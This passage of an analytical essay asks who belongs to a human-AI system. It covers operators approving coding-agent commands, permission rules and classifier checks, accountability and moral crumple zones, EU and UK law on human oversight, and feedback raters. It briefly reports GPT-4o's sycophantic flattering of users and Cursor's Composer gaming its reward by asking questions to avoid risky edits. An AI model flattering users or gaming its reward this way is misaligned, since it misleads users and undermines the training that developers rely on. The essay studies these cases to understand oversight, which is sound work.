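The hardest problem is that the operator must check a computer that the company installed because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

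Some of the suggested remedies carry over to coding agents. Operators can do the work by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. If a person has to check decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. The billing company could ask its agent to break a large change into steps that an operator can understand. Bainbridge also warns against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because operators will stop trusting it. A company that inserts fake dangerous commands to measure its operators' attention should therefore use few of them. The 1983 paper is a short argument based on other people's studies and on experience of industrial plants, so it gives good reasons to look for these problems in software work but does not measure how large they are there.

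### Standing permissions and the return to manual approval

Control can also move when the people who have it change how they use it. Lundberg and Johansson distinguish between controlling a process by acting on it continuously and by placing it inside a structure, such as a set of rules or an automated system. A user who answers each prompt is exercising continuous control, but one who writes a rule allowing a whole class of commands is using structure, because the program applies that one decision from then on.

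Many Claude Code users have made this change. According to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands (text instructions that operate a computer) by June 2026. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had rules so broad that they did nearly the same. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Sixty-two percent of users had either switched off permission checks at some time or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

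A user who writes such a rule keeps the authority to change it but no longer gets feedback on the commands it allows. If a rule written in May lets a harmful command through in June, its writer controlled that command without seeing it. An investigation of the June damage should place the writer one level up in the diagram, beside whoever sets the company's approval rules, and show that nobody was acting as the approving operator. Calling the session "human-approved" would be misleading, even though a person authorised everything the agent ran.

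The automated mode that became the default on several plans in August shifts control again. It suspends the broadest of these rules and sends the commands they cover to the classifier, while narrower rules still take effect first. The vendor's design can therefore override a user's rule on a given command, but the user can restore the rule immediately by changing mode, and an organisation's administrators can set the default mode for everyone or turn the automated mode off. The user's settings file stays the same throughout, so an analyst who relied on it alone would identify the wrong controller, and has to check which mode was active at the time.

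Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, which Anthropic treats as a sign that the agent can't make progress. Because the program counts only blocked actions, a dangerous command that the classifier wrongly allows will not return control to the user. Sessions may also rarely reach the limit, since at the payroll company Gusto only about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May had included any block.

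When it does happen, the user is in the position Bainbridge described. The agent has had repeated trouble, and the person who must now judge its commands has not been following the work. At Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, research agents run overnight and engineers review the finished code in the morning, so a request for approval could come when nobody is awake to answer it. A summary of what the agent was trying to do and each action that was blocked would give the user some of the context that plant operators used to gather before a shift.

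Control shifts during a session, so whether the user is part of the control loop may have no single answer for the whole session. An analyst can record each period of control separately, noting who could stop a command and what that person could see.

### Robotaxis: who asks, who decides and who can refuse

Remote assistance for robotaxis reverses the relation between the person and the machine. SAE International, an engineering standards body, distinguishes it from remote driving in its 2021 terminology for automated vehicles. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle, whereas a remote assistant gives it information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and the vehicle does the driving.

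In 2024 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, described how its cars get help from people. The car's software sends a person a question, such as which lane a row of traffic cones is meant to close. The person can answer or, in harder cases, suggest a path. The software uses the reply as one input among several and remains in control of the car, so it can reject the suggestion.

| Arrangement | Who asks | Who decides | Who can refuse |
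|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The agent program | The operator | The operator can refuse the command |
| Automated check that falls back to the user | The agent program, after repeated blocks | The classifier, then the user | The classifier, then the user |
| Robotaxi remote assistance | The driving software | The driving software, using the person's reply | The software can decline the person's suggestion |

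In all three arrangements a machine requests help, so knowing that a person is "in the loop" reveals little about who is in control. A billing operator can veto the agent's actions, whereas a Waymo assistant, by the company's description, cannot veto the car's. The car has something like a veto over the assistant. Smart's condition that the machine should coordinate the loop therefore fits the assistant better than the operator, which makes the assistant the better candidate for a component of the machine's thinking, despite having less control.

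Under Sutton and Barto's rule, the assistant is still outside the driving software, because the software can reject an answer but can't control which answer the assistant gives. A safety analyst would still include the assistant in the system. If the assistant names the wrong lane and the software accepts the answer, the car may drive into the roadworks, and the company can reduce that risk through training, better camera views or a clearer question. Regulators have also treated the remote person as necessary. California's 2018 rules for testing cars without a driver on board required a communication link between the vehicle and a remote operator, even though the vehicle had to be able to drive without one.

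## The accountability test: who must answer for what the system does?

Under the accountability criterion, the people who must answer for a system's actions are part of it. This criterion is convenient for managers and auditors, who often know who has to answer before they know how the system works. The billing company's log, for instance, has an account name beside every approved command. But "answering for" the rounded invoices can mean several things, and a different person may have to answer in each sense.

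### Cause, liability, explanation and blame

People contribute causally to an outcome if what they did helped bring it about. They are legally liable if the law can make them pay compensation or accept a penalty. They have a duty to explain if someone is entitled to ask them what happened and why. They deserve moral blame if they did something wrong and had no good excuse.

Suppose the company investigates Tuesday's command and finds that the developer had asked the agent to "tidy up the amounts", and that the operator approved the result after a glance. Two months earlier, an engineering manager had read operators' complaints that they had too many prompts to read, and had done nothing. The company's contracts promise accurate invoices, and its finance director has to answer the auditors' questions about them.

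| Sense of "answering for" | Who, in this case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | The developer and the operator, among others | The request led to the command, and the approval released it |
| Legal liability | The company | It promised its customers accurate invoices |
| Duty to explain | The finance director | The auditors are entitled to ask the director, who had never heard of the agent |
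| Moral blame | Mainly the engineering manager | The manager knew about the overload and could have reduced it |

The details would vary with the contract and the country, but employers commonly have to pay for mistakes their staff make at work. The coding agent might appear only in the first row, as one of the "others". It has no money to pay compensation, and although it can produce text about its reasons, the auditors will hold the finance director responsible for the explanation.

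Of the four, only causal contribution bears directly on how the system works, and even that needs a limit. In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, the philosopher Ronald Giere suggested counting only what affects the specific quality of the results. At a particle accelerator, that includes the person who keeps the beam steady but not the electricity supplier. By this standard, the operator contributed to the state of the invoices, because they would have been different if the operator had refused.

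Several people can also contribute to an outcome that none of them could have changed alone. Suppose the program needs approval from any two of three operators, and all three approve. Each can truthfully say that the command would have run without their approval. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) discusses the same problem in majority votes and describes a rule that lawyers and philosophers use to solve it. A contribution counts if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. Any two approvals were enough, and each pair needed both of its approvals, so all three operators contributed.

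### Why Giere keeps responsibility with people

Giere accepted that thinking can spread across people and instruments. His main example was the Hubble Space Telescope, where the telescope, the computers and the astronomers produce knowledge together. But Giere (2004), in *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems*, argued that researchers can explain this without treating the whole arrangement as an agent, and that only the people in it have intentions. Giere (2003), in *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition*, also saw no need to give such systems a mind or consciousness of their own.

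The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson took the opposite view, arguing that if a person and a machine perform an act together, responsibility for it may lie with the combination. *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality* (Heersmink, 2016) reports that Hanson thought we already punish such combinations. For example, when a court takes away a reckless driver's licence, it breaks up the combination of driver and car.

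Giere (2008), in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, replied that an object can be causally necessary for a harmful outcome without bearing any responsibility for it. Heersmink adds that when a driver loses their licence, only the driver minds. The car cannot experience a penalty or respond to the threat of one, so punishing it would serve no purpose.

This is the best argument for Giere's position, because much of the point of holding someone responsible is to give them a reason to act differently. Developers do correct a model after it causes damage, which changes its later behaviour, but somebody has to decide that the model needs correcting, pay for the work and judge whether it succeeded. A customer with wrong invoices would want to question those people.

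If only those who must answer for a system counted as part of it, the accountability criterion would exclude the coding agent, which wrote the command that rounded the invoices but cannot answer for anything. Giere avoids this problem by treating membership and responsibility as separate questions. The agent, the prompt and the operator are all parts of the process, but only the operator could be responsible for it.

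### When no individual has done enough wrong

In 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank while sailing from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the operating company's safety standards were very poor at every level. Yet no individual was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List uses the disaster, an example he takes from Philip Pettit, to argue that some organisations can be responsible in their own right, over and above their members.

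The gap may simply be an unfortunate fact about some harms, as when an unforeseeable crush in a town centre injures people although nobody behaved badly. List therefore doesn't rest his argument on the gap itself, and sets out three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. The candidate must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, must have reasonable access to the relevant information, and must have control over its choices. A random crowd doesn't meet these conditions, but a company with a board, reporting procedures and rules for making decisions may.

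A company's decision can also differ from what every one of its members thinks. List's example is a three-judge court, but the same could happen at the billing company. Suppose three managers must decide whether operators may approve database commands without asking the tax team. Company policy allows this only if the commands are reversible, the operators are properly trained and the log is complete.

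| | Commands reversible? | Operators trained? | Log complete? | Allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on the final question, they unanimously refuse to let operators approve commands alone. If they vote on each condition and then apply the policy, the company allows it, although every manager thinks it should not. An investigator who later looks for a manager who thought this was safe will not find one. List attributes the decision to the company because it came from the managers' votes together with the procedure for combining them.

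Someone who sides with Giere can reply that the managers chose the procedure, saw the result and could have objected. List agrees that individuals may be responsible for the roles they knowingly and voluntarily play, which include carrying out the group's actions, authorising them and designing the organisation. But he sees no reason why their shares should always add up to the group's responsibility. A manager who followed a sensible voting rule in good faith may deserve only slight criticism, even if the damage is large.

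In the billing case, the two positions differ less than they seem to. The company can refund customers, change its approval policy and publish an explanation, which are practical reasons to hold it responsible as well as its staff, but this does not make the software responsible too. Heersmink takes this middle position, accepting that a team of engineers may share responsibility for releasing a dangerous product but denying that the product has any. In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) similarly describes AI as a socio-technical ecosystem and assigns responsibility to its social component. List, however, sees no conceptual reason why a sophisticated future robot could not meet his three conditions.

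List also proposes that organisations should have to show, before they may operate where the stakes are high, that they have procedures which make them fit to be held responsible. A company deploying a coding agent, for example, might have to show who receives complaints about prompt overload and who has the authority to act on them.

### Three Mile Island and the moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had limited control over a largely automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

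One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and let cooling water drain out. Backup pipes should have supplied more, but someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

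The operators faced many alarms at once and had no direct reading of the cooling-water level. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The operators did make it worse. But the plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor, and they had directed workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The designers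 had given the operators instruments that supported the wrong conclusion. Elish complains that "human error" usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's or the manager's.

The choice of boundary can create a crumple zone before anything goes wrong. Elish also examines Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Regulators thus certify the software by itself, although it works with a crew in flight. If the failure lies in how the two interact, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed. A vendor that certifies a coding agent as safe "provided that a person reviews each command" would put the operator in much the same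 position.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Elish notes that the local police chief soon suggested that Uber would probably not be at fault. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking down and might have braked in time, so this case is less clear than Three Mile Island. Still, only the driver received a criminal penalty, although decisions by several other people contributed to the death.

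Elish closely reads accident reports and news coverage of a few well-known accidents, and focuses on public blame more than legal liability. This evidence does not show how often operators take the blame. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the public learned of those accidents, nearly two years after the first one, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer.

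Having to answer for a system does not show that someone was a working part of it. The finance director must explain Tuesday's invoices to the auditors but handled no information about the command and could not have stopped it. A component can also be a working part without being accountable to anyone, like the classifier that blocks commands in Anthropic's coding agent. The information-flow and control tests address whether the operator did any real checking.

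The accountability criterion is still useful for finding people who have to answer for an outcome but lacked the information or power to affect it. The company should either give these people both or move the duty to someone who has them.

### What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before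 anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and access to essential services. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation moved that date to 2 December 2027 and left the human-oversight obligations unchanged. The date for high-risk systems built into regulated products is now August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes largely cosmetic and argues that they only gave Brussels more time.

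A coding agent that repairs billing software would probably fall outside Annex III, so Article 14 would not require the company to have an approving operator. A program that rates customers' creditworthiness would generally fall under Annex III, and Article 26 would then also require the company to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act gives the overseer a job but places the legal duties on companies. The provider has to build a system that someone can oversee, and the company using it has to choose a suitable overseer and support them. A regulator who finds that the overseer approved everything could ask whether the screen showed enough to justify a refusal, and whether the employer allowed time to read it. This makes it harder for a company to use the overseer as a crumple zone, although it does not stop an employer from disciplining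 them.

Article 14 comes close to the previous section's conditions for effective control, since it covers understanding, information and a working means of intervention. But it concerns what the overseer is able to do, and a person with all these abilities might still approve each output without reading it.

### When a human decision counts as automated

Under European data-protection law, more depends on what the person actually did. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the explicit consent of the person affected.

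Suppose the billing company's software also lists customers who seem unlikely to pay, and a clerk clicks to cut off their service. If the click counts as a human decision, Article 22 does not apply. Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A clerk who has no access to the customers' accounts and must confirm 300 names a day would probably not qualify.

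The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that the lenders made the decisions.

The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with low scores. So the loan application was in effect decided when SCHUFA's software produced the score, even though a separate firm formally refused the loan.

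The court was also concerned about who could explain the refusal. The lender had the score but not the method behind it. If SCHUFA's calculation counted only as preparation for the lender's decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant the explanation that the law requires for automated decisions, and the lender could not give it. By treating the score as a decision, the court placed the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which had the information.

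This reasoning resembles the information-flow criterion. If an analyst can predict nearly every refusal from the score, including the lender's staff in the system adds little to the explanation. But the court did not set a percentage for strong reliance, and a high rate of agreement does not prove it by itself. A loan officer might study each application carefully and still agree with an accurate score 99 times in 100. The analyst would also need to know what the officer read, how long the review took and what happened in the one case where the officer departed from the score.

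The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses a similar idea. It treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, but it lets ministers make regulations about which cases qualify.

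The same Act gives organisations more freedom to make significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They still have to tell people about the decisions, let them contest the result and have a person intervene on request. A British company that used software to cut off customers might therefore admit that the process was automatic and offer a review afterwards, instead of employing a clerk to click through the list. That would show customers more accurately who decides.

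These rules do not settle the boundary of the billing system as a whole, because they apply to significant decisions about individuals, and rounding an invoice by a fraction of a cent is unlikely to be one. But they show how a boundary can be drawn by actual influence. A court may treat a decision as though no person was involved, even though the clerk is on the payroll, appears in the procedure and clicks the button.

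### Humanwashing, and its reverse

If legal protection depends on a decision being solely automated, a company has a reason to put a person in the process and say little about what they do. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role.

Their term "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to present a system in the best possible light without disclosing its possible drawbacks. They trace part of the problem to the word "loop". In a control loop, a person receives information and sends instructions back to the machine. But a colleague who is "kept in the loop" only receives information, and nobody normally expects them to act on it. A vendor can use the phrase when a person is merely kept informed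 and let customers assume that the person controls the system.

In *Humanwashing*, a position paper, Wilson and colleagues rely on evidence from other researchers. They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance in decision tasks but improved it in tasks that involved creating something. It also reduced performance where the AI alone was better than the person, and improved it where the person was better. A more capable model could therefore make a human check less useful. Wilson and colleagues also cite Ben Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed government algorithms and help agencies avoid accountability for the resulting harm.

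The review undermines the assumption that adding a person automatically improves decisions. It doesn't show that removing the person would be safe, or how often companies mislead anyone. Measuring how often they do would require comparing what vendors claim with what their reviewers do, which Wilson and colleagues propose to study through surveys and workplace observation.

In the meantime, they suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. If no effect is evident, they conclude that the claim is probably humanwashing. The billing company could answer by reporting how often operators refuse, how long they spend on each prompt and which commands their refusals prevented.

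Some companies have done the reverse and presented human work as automation. Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants in the United States. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders. The vast majority of orders taken by the version in question required human intervention. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

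The accountability criterion would exclude the order-takers, because they had no public role and did not have to answer to the restaurants' customers. But any explanation of how the system got an order right would have to include them. Leaving them out of the company's description also hid a cost, because a business that needs a person for most orders must hire more people as it grows. An analyst should therefore check a claim of full automation as carefully as a claim of human oversight, starting with who was working when the system produced its results.

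## Feedback raters: people whose judgements are stored in the model

The raters who helped train the billing agent's model finished work months before the agent rounded the invoices. Their judgements affected Tuesday's session only through the model's weights (its parameters). Whether the raters belong to the system depends on how their judgements get into the weights and on how long a period the analyst studies.

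### From a comparison to a change in the weights

Suppose a rater sees two answers to a request to tidy a database. Answer A explains what a command will change before proposing it, and answer B gives only the command. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and the gap between the scores serves as a prediction of the rater's choice:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the reward model predicts a 73 percent chance that the rater will choose A. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the choice the rater actually made.

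An unexpected choice changes the reward model more than an expected one. In a simplified example, training moves the two scores directly, with a step size of 0.5. If the rater picks A, as predicted, each score moves by 0.5 × (1 − 0.73), or about 0.13. The gap widens to 1.27 and the predicted chance of A rises to 78 percent. If the rater picks B, each score moves by about 0.37, the gap shrinks to 0.27 and the predicted chance of A falls to 57 percent. In practice, training changes weights that affect every score, so one choice about a database also slightly alters the scores of answers the rater never saw.

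When developers use these scores to train the main model, they usually subtract β times a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. If A and B are the only possible answers and start out equally likely, the best trade-off between score and penalty gives odds of e^((r_A − r_B)/β) in favour of A. With a score gap of 1.27 and β at 1, the model gives answer A 78 percent of the time, which matches the raters' predicted preference. With β at 0.5, it gives answer A 93 percent of the time. Training can therefore make the model almost always give an answer that raters only usually prefer, so the weights are not a simple record of the raters' votes.

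### Forty contractors and what came after them

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first rater workforces behind a commercial language model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They wrote example answers for the system to imitate and ranked between four and nine of its answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT, and raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

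The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. To see whether a reward model learned only the tastes of its own raters, Ouyang and colleagues divided the team into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6 percent of the left-out group's choices, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they had learned from. Within this team, it made little difference which individuals did the rating.

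*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most model providers still rely heavily on human comparisons, with little transparency, and that one major provider also uses Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), developers have turned to rubrics for open-ended work that automatic tests cannot check. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that an AI judge scores one by one.

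Experts may write these rubrics, or a model may generate them from reference answers. The billing agent's "raters" could therefore include a database specialist who wrote ten criteria and never compared two answers. *JudgmentBench* (2026) notes that much of the research assumes rubrics and preferences are about equally informative, and offers a dataset for comparing them.

### Why fixed weights seem to put raters outside

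The best argument for leaving raters out uses an idea from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* explains, C screens off A from E if, once we know C, learning A does not change the probability of E. This typically happens when A affects E only through C. Ratings affect the agent's output only through the weights, so for any given input

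I(next output; ratings | weights) = 0

This is the leftover influence from the information-flow test, with the weights as the machine state. It is zero for the raters, whereas for an operator it may be small. On this view, raters, like the teachers of an engineer or the builders of a bridge, helped to make something that now works without them.

The equation holds only if "weights" covers everything in the running product that the ratings changed. If the vendor also uses the reward model to choose between answers during a session, the analyst has to include the reward model's weights. The description of the weights also has to be exact. In the encyclopedia's example, two billiard balls tend to fall into pockets together. Knowing the exact angle of their collision screens off one result from the other, but knowing only that they collided does not. Similarly, someone who knows only the model's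 name can still learn about its likely behaviour from the instructions its raters followed.

Screening off is also a poor guide to which explanation is useful. InstructGPT tended to hedge even when a question had a fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what the model knew. The weights contain all the information needed to produce the hedging, but a developer who wants to stop it would learn more from the raters' instructions.

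A more serious weakness is that the same argument would exclude the approving operator. Once the program has released a command, knowing that the operator approved it does not help predict what happens to the invoices. No investigator would leave the operator out for that reason, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a cause screened off by an intermediate step is still a cause, though a more distant one. The weights already existed when Tuesday's repair began, whereas the approval happened during it, so the argument excludes the raters only because the analyst chose a starting point after they had finished.

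### When retraining brings raters back

Raters may count as part of the system if the analysis extends back to when they made their judgements. Hollan and colleagues allow a cognitive process to extend through time, and Hutchins gives an example in *Cognition, Distributed*. Ship's navigators use a three-minute rule, by which a ship's speed in knots equals the number of hundreds of yards it covers in three minutes, so 1,500 yards means 15 knots. Hutchins describes such rules as partial solutions that have crystallised into tools. The model's weights similarly preserve the raters' old judgements in a form the agent can use again.

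But nobody would count the inventor of the three-minute rule as a member of today's navigation team, so a stored judgement can't be enough to make someone part of the system. The inventor never hears how the rule worked out. Raters may have a continuing connection, because developers can ask them to judge the new model's answers and then use those judgements to train the next one. If W₁ stands for the current weights and R₁ for the ratings of that model's answers, then

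W₂ = F(W₁, R₁)

where F is the training procedure. The current weights do not contain R₁, so I(later outputs; R₁ | W₁) will usually be greater than zero. To explain how the agent's behaviour changes from one version to the next, an analyst needs the ratings.

Hutchins's suggestion of drawing a boundary where interaction drops sharply also gives different results for different periods. The raters and the model do not interact during a single repair, but over a year of updates they may interact a great deal in both directions, depending on the developer. Ouyang and colleagues could repeat their cycle of rating and training, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so influence ran mostly one way, from the raters to the model.

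### How ChatGPT's users became raters

Users of a finished product can also become raters, sometimes with unwelcome results. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

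The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

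OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night, to reduce the problem quickly, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users' ratings helped to train the model. A small number of users also tried it before the release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, largely because of the users' response. A person who clicked a thumbs-up was a customer during that conversation, and became a feedback rater when OpenAI used the click for training.

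The case is good evidence that users' ratings can affect the answers a model later gives them, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI did not measure how much each change contributed. Sunday's repair also matters to the screening-off argument, because the new system prompt changed the model's answers while its weights stayed the same. An analyst who recorded only the weights would have missed this change.

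### A model that changes during the working day

Retraining can be much faster. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on how users respond to the model's work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle in which software collects users' interactions, converts them into rewards and adjusts the weights. Cursor then tests the result and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. For an earlier model that suggests edits as people type, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step.

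These users may rate the model without pressing a rating button. In one comparison, Cursor tracked how often the agent's edits stayed in the user's code, which rose by 2.28 percent, and how often users sent a dissatisfied follow-up message, which fell by 3.13 percent. Deleting a bad edit can therefore become feedback, even when the developer is only repairing code.

The engineers' reward rules can distort what users meant by their reactions. At one point Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

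Jackson and colleagues describe the user as part of Composer's "production environment", along with the computer that runs its commands. This is the usual language of reinforcement learning, and it is accurate for a single session. Over a day, however, users' reactions help determine the model's weights, and an overnight job could outlast the version of the model that started it. One user's contribution is tiny among billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), so users as a group have a much stronger claim to be part of the system than any individual user.

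### Influence without control

The InstructGPT raters had considerable influence as a group but little control. OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and chose them partly for agreeing with the researchers, with a rough threshold of 75 percent. The researchers told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training, then reversed that order for the final evaluations. Raters were supposed to follow the instructions even if they disagreed, so the ratings reflected the researchers' priorities as well as the raters' own judgement.

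Raters could skip a prompt if its purpose was very unclear, and the researchers generally told them to skip work that needed expertise they lacked. But skipping a prompt does not stop a release. Raters could not see where an answer would appear or who would rely on it. In a safety control diagram, they would supply feedback to the developer, who controls the model by choosing the instructions, reward and release date. Similarly, ChatGPT's users could see how an answer affected their own conversation, but not how their ratings would affect the 500 million people who used the product each week.

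Accountability points even more clearly to the developer. A customer with wrong invoices would complain to the billing company, which might turn to the model's vendor, which might have hired raters through another firm. Nobody could realistically trace the rounding command to one contractor's choice, because many thousands of choices had altered the same weights. For most of its comparisons, OpenAI chose to pay only one contractor for a judgement, so a careless choice often had no second opinion to correct it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI accepted that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

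Raters may be worth studying even if they aren't accountable for the system. Dignum argues that AI only appears to work autonomously because enough people classify data, collect it and maintain the system, and cites Kate Crawford's account of poorly paid workers in data-labelling farms. An auditor who wants to know whose labour a product depends on has to include the raters, even if they are irrelevant to a particular harmful incident. The InstructGPT raters were a small team that worked closely with the researchers, so their conditions in 2022 are a poor guide to those of the much larger workforce that has rated models since.

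### Does an AI judge change the boundary?

If the vendor replaces its raters with an AI judge, the judge should have the same status as the raters by the substitution test. Smart's reasoning about the back-up processor supports this for the training process, since whatever produced the preferences was part of what trained the model. Once the weights are fixed, they screen off the judge's scores as completely as they screened off the raters' choices. Running on the vendor's computers does not make the judge part of Tuesday's session.

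The replacement changes which people matter. Someone has to choose the judge and write its principles or rubric, and the judge may itself have learned from earlier human comparisons. The people who made those comparisons are now one step further from the agent's behaviour, while the author of a rubric may have more control because no contractor interprets it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* warns that rubric-based training depends strongly on the quality of the judge. A single judge could make the same mistake every time, without the disagreement that forty contractors would show over a doubtful answer.

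An automated judge can also keep working after training ends. If the vendor uses it to block bad commands while the agent runs, its decisions affect what happens next, beyond any effect already stored in the agent's weights. It then does the job of an approving operator, and the analyst should classify it as one.

### Fix the time span before classifying a rater

The written question already specifies a period, so the analyst should next list every change to the weights and the system prompt in that period. This may require asking the vendor. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had said too little about them in its release notes. If ratings given during the period could have affected the weights before it ended, the people who gave them belong inside the boundary. Otherwise they belong to the environment,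 although their earlier work may still be worth mentioning as a cause.

The billing company could get different answers for the same raters, depending on its question. The cases below are invented.

| Question | Period | Could new ratings reach the weights? | Place of the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent round the invoices? | Tuesday afternoon, with one fixed model | No | Environment |
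| Why does the agent explain its commands less often than in spring? | Six months, with two retrained models | Yes, before the second update | Part of the system |
| Why did the agent's behaviour change overnight? | Twelve hours, with updates every five hours | Yes, including users' reactions | Environment for one version of the model, part of the system for the whole night |

When retraining is continuous, the analyst should report both answers and give the period for each. For the overnight case, the report could state that users' reactions did not affect the version that started the job but helped train the version that finished it.

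## Reviewing engineers: people who check work and change the system

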